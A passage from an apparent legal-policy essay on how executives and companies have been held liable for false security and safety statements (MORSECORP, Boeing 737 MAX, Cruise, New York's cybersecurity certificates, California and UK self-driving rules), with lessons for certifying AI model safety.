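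Turner also described a drawback of using internal messages as evidence. Security staff discuss risks all day, and many feared that a regulator would treat those discussions as admissions of fraud. He said that some supervision of their communications by company lawyers was now advisable, although too much could discourage candour. Turner was defending a client, but the concern is plausible. It probably applies more strongly to specimen B than to specimen A, because a case over specimen B would depend more on what people wrote privately. That gives the company a reason to discourage its safety team from putting worries in writing.

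Insiders can also be wrong about the facts. A former SolarWinds marketing employee had publicly claimed that he warned the company about security problems. When Turner's colleague Sean Berkowitz cross-examined him and asked whether he lacked enough information to support his allegations, he replied, "This is becoming very apparent, yes."

### Security scores and the False Claims Act

American defence contractors make much more precise statements about security. Contracts that involve sensitive but unclassified information require them to implement the 110 controls in NIST Special Publication 800-171. A contractor scores itself against the list and files the result with the Defense Department. It starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each missing control, depending on how much damage the gap could do, so the lowest possible score is -203.

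The score only records which controls a company has implemented, so it is a process attestation in numerical form, even though it looks like a measurement of how secure the company is. An assessor can check it by going through the list of controls, and two assessors might differ by a few points over a borderline one.

More recently the department has added a personal statement to the score. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which it began writing into contracts in November 2025, a senior official at the contractor must affirm, then reaffirm every year, that the company has implemented the required controls and will maintain them. An inspector can check immediately whether the controls are in place, but to show that the promise to maintain them was dishonest, a prosecutor would have to prove that the official never meant to keep it.

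MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was -142. It had lost 252 of a possible 313 points, far too many to explain by disagreement over borderline controls. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million in March 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

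The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, a civil law against knowingly claiming federal money that one isn't owed. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. It didn't have to prove a security breach either, and the Department of Justice mentioned none when it announced the settlement. The government complained that it had paid for security it didn't get. *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains that MORSECORP's payments depended partly on its compliance with the security requirements. That makes materiality fairly easy to prove. If the government bought AI models on condition that the developer had run certain tests, a false statement about the tests could presumably lead to a similar case.

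The delay in correcting the score also mattered. Byers, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or MORSE*, describe the settlement as the first under the Act based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after an outsider found a lower one. MORSECORP's admissions don't establish that anyone knew the score was wrong in January 2021, but the company had reason to doubt it from July 2022. An AI certificate could also need correcting after it is signed. If a company finds in May that it ran a required evaluation on the wrong version of the model, the chief executive who signed specimen A in March may have been honest then, but should now correct the certificate. A law could require correction within a fixed period, such as 30 days, which would give prosecutors a second, simpler question to ask about what the signer knew.

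Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the whistleblower as Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, and notes that he also sued its chief executive. The Department of Justice announced a payment only from the company. The Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and Berich received $851,000. A reward of that size gives the people who know whether a score is accurate a strong reason to speak up, and a similar reward might work for evaluation logs.

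According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth under a cyber-fraud initiative the department announced in 2021. The two largest settlements were for about $11 million each. Nine in under four years is a small number given how many contractors file scores, but the government did win money over inaccurate statements about controls, which it failed to do in SolarWinds.

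### A criminal case over missing controls

In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced the indictment of Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor in Virginia. The charges are major government fraud, two counts of wire fraud and two counts of obstructing federal audits, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Cloud Fraud* (2025). Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison.

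According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the federal government's main purchasing agency, prosecutors allege that Hillmer falsely told officials from about March 2020 to at least November 2021 that a cloud computing platform had the required security controls. Six agencies used the platform or planned to, under contracts worth about $250 million. According to the indictment, as summarised by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, employees and outside consultants had warned that the platform lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring. Hillmer allegedly made the false statements anyway to win approval at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

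If the allegations are true, prosecutors in this case could call people who had warned that controls were missing, and might also be able to introduce written warnings. The prosecutors of HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy lacked this advantage and relied largely on confessed participants in the fraud to show what he knew.

The case was still at the pre-trial stage in spring 2026, and an indictment is only an accusation. In February, Hillmer asked for a bill of particulars, a more detailed account of the charges that a defendant can request when an indictment isn't precise enough to prepare a defence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard argument on the request on 29 April. A signed certificate would probably make an indictment more precise, because prosecutors could identify the date, the signer and the exact sentence they considered false. That is harder when they allege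 a scheme that ran for 20 months.

### New York's second form

New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other financial companies it regulates to report each year on whether they complied with its cybersecurity rule. Under the original version of section 500.17, the only report they could file was a certificate of compliance. An early guide on JD Supra explains that a company could submit the certificate only if it complied with every applicable requirement. BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It* notes that any lapse prevented a company from certifying, even a minor one that the company had quickly fixed.

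A rule like this rewards people for not looking for security problems. Almost any large bank could find one over a year, perhaps an old account that somebody forgot to close. Its executives could then withhold the certificate, and look worse than competitors who hadn't checked as carefully, or sign something they knew to be untrue.

The department later amended the rule. Since April 2024, a company that can't certify has had to file an acknowledgement of noncompliance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The acknowledgement must list every section of the rule that the company materially failed to meet, describe each failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has been fixed. The certificate now covers only "material" compliance, so a forgotten account needn't prevent anyone from signing. The chief executive and the CISO must both sign whichever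 form the company files, whereas the old rule didn't require either signature.

The second form makes certification more honest because an executive who finds a serious gap can now report it and still satisfy the filing requirement. An executive who signs a false certificate can no longer say, as under the old rule, that there was no alternative. The regulator also learns more from a certificate, since the company could have filed the other form.

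A company that acknowledges a failure, however, gives the regulator a list of its own violations and may still face a penalty for them. Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* warns that a false statement to the department is actionable "in addition to any substantive violations", and that the person who certifies could be personally liable. A company unsure whether it complies therefore has to weigh admitting a failure against the chance that nobody will check its certificate. It also has some room to persuade itself that any gap isn't "material".

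Companies must keep supporting documents for five years so that their filings can be checked, according to *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, which the trade association Big I New York wrote for its member insurance agencies. Most of these agencies have no chief information security officer, and where one person both runs the agency and handles its security, that person signs in both spaces, so the second signature adds very little. It is worth more at a large company, where a security chief may refuse to sign a filing that the chief executive wants to submit.

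The department has punished false certificates, though usually along with other failings. In April 2021 it announced a $3 million penalty against the brokerage National Securities Corporation, which had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. That gap was easy to establish, but the brokerage had also failed to report two security incidents, so it's hard to say how much of the penalty was for the certificate.

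An AI law could copy the two forms fairly directly. A chief executive would sign either specimen A or an acknowledgement listing the evaluations the company had skipped, the reasons, and the date by which it would run them. An executive too unsure to sign specimen B could instead acknowledge that the company hadn't been able to establish that the risk was reasonable.

The effect of filing an acknowledgement would then depend largely on whether the AI company could still release its model. A New York bank stays open while it fixes its login security. If the AI company had to withhold its model, the pressure to sign specimen B would return. If it could release the model, the public would have an honest warning about a product already on sale.

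### Compliance without security

A company can satisfy every control on a list and still suffer a breach, because the list is based on past attacks and attackers look for whatever it leaves out. Controls still help, since they close the easy routes and force attackers to find harder ones. But one can't infer from a perfect score of 110 that a break-in is unlikely, or from MORSECORP's very low score that one occurred.

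The SEC eventually accepted that SolarWinds had put in place many of the practices it described, but the Russian attack still succeeded. The SEC had alleged that the attackers exploited some of the company's poor practices, while SolarWinds replied that nobody knew how they had got in. If SolarWinds was right, nobody can say which control, if any, would have kept them out.

SolarWinds' customers were in a worse position, because the attackers had hidden their code in an update to its Orion software. Security guides tell organisations to install updates promptly because updates repair known vulnerabilities. SolarWinds at first estimated that up to 18,000 customers could be affected, and later put the actual number at about 100. Any of them could have truthfully certified that they installed Orion's updates on time, even though doing so would have let in the malicious code.

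## Boeing's statements that the 737 MAX was safe

Boeing vouched for the product itself, whereas SolarWinds mostly described its precautions. After one of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018, Boeing assured passengers in a press release that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Although it wasn't made in a certificate, this was a substantive safety claim much like specimen B, and Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later paid penalties over it.

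### The first crash and the press release

Boeing designed the 737 MAX in 2011, under pressure from a competitor. The new design tended to pitch the nose up, so engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it down. They first intended MCAS to work only at high speeds, outside normal flight, but later extended it to speeds at which airliners regularly fly.

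Meanwhile, a group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was deciding how much training pilots would need. The group relied on the original description of MCAS when it provisionally accepted a short computer course and agreed that the flight manuals needn't mention the system. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

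Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Investigators found that a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. In November, Boeing's internal Safety Review Board concluded that a crew in that situation would have a lot to do in little time, and called this an "airplane safety issue" that Boeing had to fix. Boeing's engineers decided to redesign MCAS, but thought airlines could keep flying the plane in the meantime. The FAA reached similar conclusions, though it wanted the redesign much sooner.

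Based on the SEC's order, Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022) reports that Muilenburg learned of the board's conclusions in mid-November, while his staff were drafting a press release. Some drafts mentioned that Boeing was working with the FAA to speed up a software update for MCAS. By 20 November the share price had fallen more than 11%, and Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was "spending too much time playing defense". He suggested removing the mention of the redesign from the draft.

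Boeing's 27 November release didn't mention MCAS. Boeing picked out facts pointing towards pilot error and poor maintenance from an official Indonesian report, and included the assurance about safety. Its shares rose 4.8%. A senior official at the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, complained to Boeing that the release was "not appropriate" because the company had selected facts to lead readers to its conclusion.

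### The second crash and Muilenburg's assurances

Boeing then reviewed the plane's certification process. The reviewers concluded that it had complied with FAA regulations but found gaps in the paperwork. For example, nobody had documented the reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals and training.

Boeing's lawyers also found chat messages from November 2016 in which Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, told a colleague about MCAS "running rampant" in the simulator and wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The reviewers hadn't known about the messages. The lawyers told Muilenburg about the messages, which he considered "concerning", according to the SEC's order as quoted by Legal Dive.

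Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and investigators again found that MCAS had activated repeatedly when it shouldn't have. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX. On an earnings call in April, Muilenburg denied that any "surprise or gap" had "somehow slipped through a certification process". He also told analysts and reporters that Boeing had rechecked its design and certification work and had "followed exactly the steps" that reliably lead to safe aircraft.

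Unlike the press release, these April statements were mostly about process. They were also broader than specimen A. Certifying that the company ran a list of tests leaves open whether the tests missed anything, but Muilenburg said that nothing had been missed.

### Why the SEC won a penalty

On 22 September 2022, the SEC (2022) announced that Boeing had agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle its charges. Neither admitted or denied the agency's findings. The charges were under sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which cover misleading statements and practices in the sale of securities and don't require an intent to deceive. The SEC found only that Boeing and Muilenburg had failed to exercise reasonable care.

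The SEC never had to prove that the 737 MAX was unsafe. That would have been hard to prove in November 2018, because a single crash is little evidence of an aircraft's long-run accident rate, and both Boeing's engineers and the FAA thought the plane could keep flying. Muilenburg may well have sincerely believed that it was as safe as any other. Sources also differ on the cause of the crashes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes them to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. A Seattle Times article republished as AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* mainly attributes them to the software's design, which allowed one faulty sensor to activate it.

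The SEC could avoid that argument by comparing the press release with Boeing's own files. Someone who read "as safe as any airplane" after a crash wouldn't expect the company's safety board to have just identified an ongoing safety issue, or its engineers to have started redesigning the system involved. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about opinions in *Omnicare*. The evidence was unusually good because earlier drafts of the press release had mentioned the redesign. Removing it looks like more than carelessness, but the SEC charged only negligence, so it didn't have to argue about what Muilenburg intended.

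The same approach worked for the April statements, although Boeing's own review gave them some support. The missing paperwork and the chat raised the question of whether the FAA had known that MCAS worked at lower speeds. The SEC could leave that question open, because it was enough that Muilenburg had reason to think there might be a gap and told investors there was none. If he had said that the review found the process compliant but some records were missing, and that Boeing was looking into them, the SEC would have had much less to complain about.

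Boeing and Muilenburg settled, so no judge ruled on these arguments. The defendants could have argued that the press release was puffery, which is what Judge Engelmayer called SolarWinds' podcasts and blog posts. That would probably have been a weak defence, because after the crash investors wanted to know whether the plane was safe.

The SEC's approach is also limited to protecting investors. Section 17(a) covers the offer and sale of securities, and Boeing sold debt several times in 2019 without correcting its earlier statements. Passengers on the second flight, or people harmed by an AI model, would need the protection of some other law. The states that have sued OpenAI over its safety statements also have to rely on other laws.

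Private investors have had a harder time than the SEC. In *College Retirement Equities Fund, et al. v. The Boeing Company, et al* (2026), a group of funds accused Boeing, Muilenburg and three other former executives of making 341 false or misleading statements. The funds sued for fraud under the Securities Exchange Act, a different statute from the one the SEC used, so they can't rely on negligence. In March 2026, Judge Manish Shah of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois granted the defendants' motion to dismiss "in large part" but let some claims continue, according to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action Against Leading Commercial* (2026).

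### The criminal charge against Boeing

The criminal cases concerned what Boeing's staff had told the FAA about MCAS before either crash. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. The U.S. Department of Justice (2021) cited a January 2017 email in which a Boeing employee asked the FAA to "Delete MCAS" from its report on the aircraft. To decide that case, a jury would have had to determine what the pilots knew about the software and what they told the FAA, but not how safe the plane was.

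Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge and later drop it if the company keeps its promises. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) reports that only $243.6 million of the total was a criminal penalty, while $1.77 billion went to Boeing's airline customers and $500 million to a fund for the victims' families.

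The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the department decided Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme for preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, as set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

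In May 2025 the department changed course and signed a non-prosecution agreement, which required Boeing to pay $1.1 billion and take remedial steps. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He agreed with the victims' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reports. According to The Texas Lawbook, he also called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious" because the department already had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer.

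The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. In May, it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The Justice Department can bring the charge back only if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

Prosecutors had a strong case on a narrow question of fact and still chose not to take it to trial. A clearer statement wouldn't have changed that choice. The signed confession exposed only the company to liability, whereas a certificate would also have exposed the people who signed it. The 2021 agreement explicitly cleared Boeing's senior management.

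### The trial of Mark Forkner

Forkner was the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* lists two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four counts of wire fraud. The judge dismissed the aircraft parts counts before trial because MCAS didn't count as a "part". The statute's definition lists items such as frames, engines and propellers, according to the defence firm's slides, Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022). Yet Boeing's agreement with the Department had described MCAS as "an important aircraft part". An AI law could have the same problem if it required a certificate about a "model" without saying whether that includes the filters and other safeguards around it.

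On the wire fraud counts, prosecutors argued that Forkner had cheated airlines by hiding the change to MCAS from the FAA. They had to prove that he knew about the change. The chat seemed to show that he did, though he wrote in it that he had lied "unknowingly", so any crime would have been keeping quiet afterwards. The defence said he had only seen a fault in the simulator. Barry St. Germain, a Boeing test pilot and engineer, testified that Forkner had reported a malfunction at the time, and that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions being simulated.

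The other main evidence was testimony from David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, that Forkner had called to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speeds and that Loffing had told him it did. The defence pointed out that there was no email, text or memo about the call. It also showed that the engineering department had kept sending Forkner's group a document with the old information. Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, testified that he had lied, but she could only say what he had told her, not what he knew.

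His lawyers also argued that Boeing's executives and engineers had not kept him informed, and called the affair a "massive corporate failure", according to JD Supra's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal*. The jury acquitted him on 23 March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation.

Richard Scrushy's lawyers had blamed his subordinates at HealthSouth, while Forkner's blamed the company. Some engineers at Boeing knew that MCAS had changed, but it was Forkner's job to advise the FAA about training and manuals. A certificate might have helped. If Forkner had had to sign a statement of the speeds at which MCAS operated, with the chief engineer's confirmation attached, either the FAA would have learned of the change or prosecutors would have had a document showing who misstated the speeds.

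The SEC made better use of the chat six months after the acquittal. Its case held whether or not Forkner had really lied, because Muilenburg knew that an employee had claimed to have lied, and that was reason enough not to rule out any gap.

### "Our model is safe"

Suppose an AI company's safety team reports that a few simple prompts can get past a model's safeguards and make it give detailed help with making a nerve agent. Engineers start work on a fix. The chief executive deletes a sentence about the problem from the launch announcement but leaves in "our model is safe". If the company is selling shares, the SEC could bring a case much like the one it brought against Boeing. The SEC would have to show that the report existed, that the executive had read it, and that investors would have cared. It wouldn't have to show that the model posed an unreasonable risk, and it wouldn't matter much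 if the executive sincerely expected the fix to arrive in time.

The executive's best reply would be that the finding was too minor to mention. *Omnicare* allows for this, since a company need not disclose every junior lawyer's doubts. Boeing's press release was hard to defend on that ground because a formal board had reached the conclusion and engineers were acting on it. The chat was only a message from one employee to another, but it still counted against Muilenburg in April because he had denied that there was any gap at all. The more absolute an assurance is, the less contrary evidence is needed to make it misleading. An executive who said "our tests found one serious weakness, which we are fixing, and we think the remaining risk is acceptable" would be much safer legally and would tell the public more.

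The SEC's reasoning doesn't require a disaster, but Boeing made each statement after a crash, and crash investigators read internal email. If nobody has been hurt, a regulator may never learn of the nerve-agent report unless an employee reveals it.

An executive who has no contrary findings is in a much stronger position. If the company tested the model thoroughly and found nothing alarming, "our model is safe" may be overconfident, but a regulator has no hidden fact contradicting it and would have to argue about the risk itself. If the company hardly tested the model, a regulator could still argue that vouching for it was careless, and *Omnicare* supports the idea that readers expect some inquiry. That case would be weaker than the one against Boeing, because no internal document contradicts the executive.

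This gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Corporate law partly counteracts that incentive. Boeing's shareholders accused its directors of a "complete failure to establish a reporting system for airplane safety", and the directors settled for $237.5 million in 2021. But the shareholders had alleged a conscious breach of duty, which is hard to prove against directors who merely asked too few questions. A law that required specified tests and a signed process attestation would address the incentive more directly. The company would have to produce the findings, and an executive who then called the model safe would risk contradicting them.

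## Safety certificates for self-driving vehicles

A company needs a deployment permit to run self-driving cars on California's roads outside the state's testing programme. To get one, it must vouch for the cars' safety to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), whereas Boeing's assurance to passengers that the 737 MAX was safe was voluntary. Self-driving cars depend heavily on machine learning, so this requirement is probably the closest thing in existing law to a safety certificate for an AI model.

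### What California requires

Under California's current deployment rules, set out in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the manufacturer certifies that it "has conducted test and validation methods and is satisfied", based on the results, that its vehicles "are safe for deployment on public roads". This statement combines a process clause (the company ran tests), a belief clause (the company is satisfied with the results) and a safety clause (the vehicles are safe).

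The process clause is weak on its own because it names no tests. A company that had run one short simulation could probably sign it truthfully. Other parts of the application are stricter. The manufacturer of an ordinary car must certify that it has tested at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads, throughout the places and conditions in which the car will operate. The minimum for heavy trucks is a million miles, half of them under a permit for driverless testing. An investigator can check those figures against the vehicles' logs.

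The manufacturer also certifies some specific facts about the product. For example, a recorder in each car must save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and since July 2026 staff must be available to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. Anyone could test the second requirement by calling the line and timing the answer. A statement about a product can therefore be as easy to check as one about process if it concerns one definite feature. An AI company could similarly certify that its model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests at least 99% of the time, which is much easier to test than a claim that the model is safe.

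The belief clause makes the certificate an opinion statement, so a crash wouldn't prove it false. A prosecutor would need evidence that the company wasn't satisfied, and it isn't obvious whose opinion counts as the company's if the chief engineer has doubts and the chief executive doesn't. The reference to test results helps the prosecutor because, under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, someone who gives a reason for an opinion also vouches for the reason. If the tests went badly and the company applied anyway because it had promised investors a launch date, its satisfaction wasn't based on the results.

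The public presumably cares most about the remaining clause, which covers safety. The manufacturer states only that it is satisfied that its vehicles are safe, without asserting outright that they are, and the clause sets no threshold for "safe".

The California DMV announced the new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (28 April 2026). They require each applicant to describe a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. The safety case must cover what happens when parts fail, what happens when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, the safety of the AI, cybersecurity, and day-to-day operations. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it.

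A safety case is easier to criticise than a bare statement of satisfaction. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its cars will avoid pedestrians because they detected nearly all pedestrians in its tests. A reviewer can ask whether any of those pedestrians were lying on the ground. The manufacturer may have a good answer, but it has to give one. The reviewer can find a flaw in the argument without settling whether the whole car is safe.

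The rules are less clear about who is personally responsible. Whoever completes a "plan or report" in the application must sign it under penalty of perjury and certify that its contents are correct. A description of a safety case looks like a report, but the one-sentence certificate of satisfaction may not be one, and a defence lawyer would surely argue that it isn't. The rule also doesn't require the signer to be the chief executive.

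The DMV then makes its own judgement, approving an application only if the testing satisfies it that the driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The statute, which LegiScan reproduces, requires the department to be satisfied that the vehicles "are safe to operate on public roads". This is close to specimen B, except that an official reaches the conclusion, using evidence the company supplies. That seems a sensible division of labour for AI too. An official who thinks the risk is unreasonable can refuse the permit, which is far easier than persuading a jury later that an executive knew it was unreasonable. But the official depends on what the company hands over, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it assessed pilot training for the 737 MAX.

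The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit on 30 days' notice if the manufacturer submitted "incorrect or misleading information", and immediately if the manufacturer misrepresented anything related to the safety of the driving system. Neither provision refers to what the company knew or intended. The word "misleading" also avoids the gap that the Supreme Court found in *Thompson*. For less serious problems, the DMV can restrict a fleet's size or the hours, places and weather in which the fleet operates.

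### The British safety standard

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a minister also decides whether a vehicle is safe enough. The vehicle must be capable of driving itself "safely and legally", where "safely" means "to an acceptably safe standard". This definition is almost circular, so the Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

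In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft of the principles for consultation. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, are distracted, or could drive well but don't bother to. The government's law reform advisers had also considered requiring self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. They found that people agreed self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

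The draft lists ten principles, mostly about how the car should behave, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather. It rejects a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to produce enough data and the minister must decide before the cars are on the road, while collision figures are available only afterwards.

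Driving examiners judge every day whether learners anticipated hazards well enough. People can disagree about whether a car did, but the agency that runs British driving tests has already helped adapt its examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles. Nobody has comparable experience of examining AI models for catastrophic risk.

### The British offences

The Act's main criminal offence, in section 24, applies to companies that are responsible for self-driving vehicles or are applying to be. Such a company commits the offence if it gives the government information that is false or misleading in a way that is relevant to safety. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. It is also an offence to fail to provide required safety information, or to destroy or alter it to keep the government from getting accurate information.

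The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the company knew the information was wrong, but the company can escape conviction by showing that it was as careful as could reasonably be expected. This is harder on companies than section 1001, which requires the American government to prove a knowing and wilful falsehood, but it doesn't punish a company that checked its data carefully and still made a mistake.

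The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 25 raises it to 14 years if somebody is killed or seriously injured. Suppose a company tells officials that its cars reliably stop for cyclists at night, although its tests showed that they often don't, and one of the cars later kills a cyclist at night. The prosecutor must show that accurate information would have made a reasonable person see a greater risk of that kind of accident, and that such an accident then happened. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the car drove worse than a careful and competent driver. The company has a defence if it proves that the false information no longer had a significant effect on the risk, perhaps because an update had fixed the fault.

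Companies can't go to prison, so the prison sentences matter mainly because individuals can commit these offences too. The government may require a company to nominate a consenting person to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits the section 24 offence, the nominated person also commits it, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. The company's diligence is not a defence for them. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to or connived in the offence. On a plain reading, section 25 covers these individuals too, because it applies to any person who has committed the section 24 offence.

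This would have made a large difference in a case like Richard Scrushy's, which depended on whether he knew about the fraud. A nominated person in his position would have had to show what they did to prevent false information, and having trusted their staff would be a weak defence. But the Act doesn't require a company to nominate its chief executive. A company could choose a compliance manager with little power over the engineers, and the chief executive would then be liable only for consent or connivance. An AI law could avoid this by requiring companies to nominate their chief executive.

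The Act also encourages people to be frank with investigators. Prosecutors generally can't use a person's answers to a formal request for information or an interview against that person in a criminal trial, so someone who admits that a test went badly has some protection. That protection doesn't apply in trials for giving false information or for a few related offences.

None of these offences was in force in June 2026. The official text of the Act then still marked all of Part 1, which contains them, as "prospective". The safety principles were still a draft in September, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The minister can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves the principles.

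Some less central provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act have started. Changes to the law on tampering with vehicles took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for self-driving passenger services followed on 15 May, and that restrictions on advertising begin on 7 January 2027. From then on, companies may describe a vehicle to British customers as "self-driving" or "driverless" only if the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself safely and legally. Anyone will then be able to check what was previously a vague claim by looking up the vehicle.

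### What Cruise left out

Like the British offences, the best-known criminal case about a self-driving car concerned information, not the car's safety. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

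Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarised the accident in a video call the morning after the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part didn't play because of technical difficulties. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the form required details from before, during and after the crash.

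In November 2024 prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted responsibility and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, it also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it each year. The announcement mentions no charges against individuals, although prosecutors gave Cruise credit for ensuring that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there.

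Cruise could have argued that it did not intend to mislead NHTSA, because it gave the agency the full video on the same day as the report. But it never corrected the written report, and it left the dragging out of another report ten days after the accident. Cruise settled, so no jury decided whether it had intended to mislead the agency.

Prosecutors could easily show that Cruise's report was false by comparing it with the video. They didn't need to show that its cars were unsafe, which would have been much harder. The dragging revealed a serious fault, but another driver had started the accident, and one crash is little evidence of whether a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

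The wording of the form mattered too, because it explicitly required an account of what happened after the impact. Cruise therefore couldn't plausibly say that the dragging was outside the question. Similarly, in the earlier power-grid example, the chief executive's silence about the test would be much easier to prosecute if the form required the company to describe every dangerous capability its staff had found, whether or not the framework mentioned it.

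The fine was probably the smallest part of Cruise's punishment. California revoked its permit, and the company temporarily stopped all operations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The threat of having to withdraw a model may likewise deter AI companies from making false statements more than a fine would.

If a company sent British officials a report like Cruise's once the Act was in force, it would very likely commit the section 24 offence, because the dragging would change most people's view of how safely the cars travel. The more serious offence wouldn't cover the pedestrian's injuries because they came before the report. But if another of the company's cars later dragged somebody in the same way, the people responsible for the report could face up to 14 years in prison.

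### Counting crashes

Prosecutors avoided the question of whether Cruise's cars were safe, but researchers can answer that question fairly well for a large enough fleet. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 0.01 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for the human benchmark. That is 95% fewer, or roughly three crashes compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

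Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the same cities. It counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis used, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where the taxis drove most. It included crashes regardless of who was at fault. Human drivers don't report every crash to the police. Waymo corrected for this in its figures for all injuries but not in its figures for serious injuries, so the comparison for serious crashes may be slightly unfair to Waymo.

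Waymo did this analysis itself. If it can't get the police report on a crash in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the count could miss a few serious crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. But the difference between three crashes and 58 is large, and many reports would have to be missing to explain it. Waymo also identifies the federal crash reports it used, so outsiders can repeat much of the analysis.

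The comparison depends on companies reporting their crashes honestly. If Waymo left details out of its reports, as Cruise did, a crash could end up in the wrong category, making the rate look better than it was. So a process attestation that a company has reported every crash accurately both shows good conduct and gives people more reason to trust the company's safety claim.

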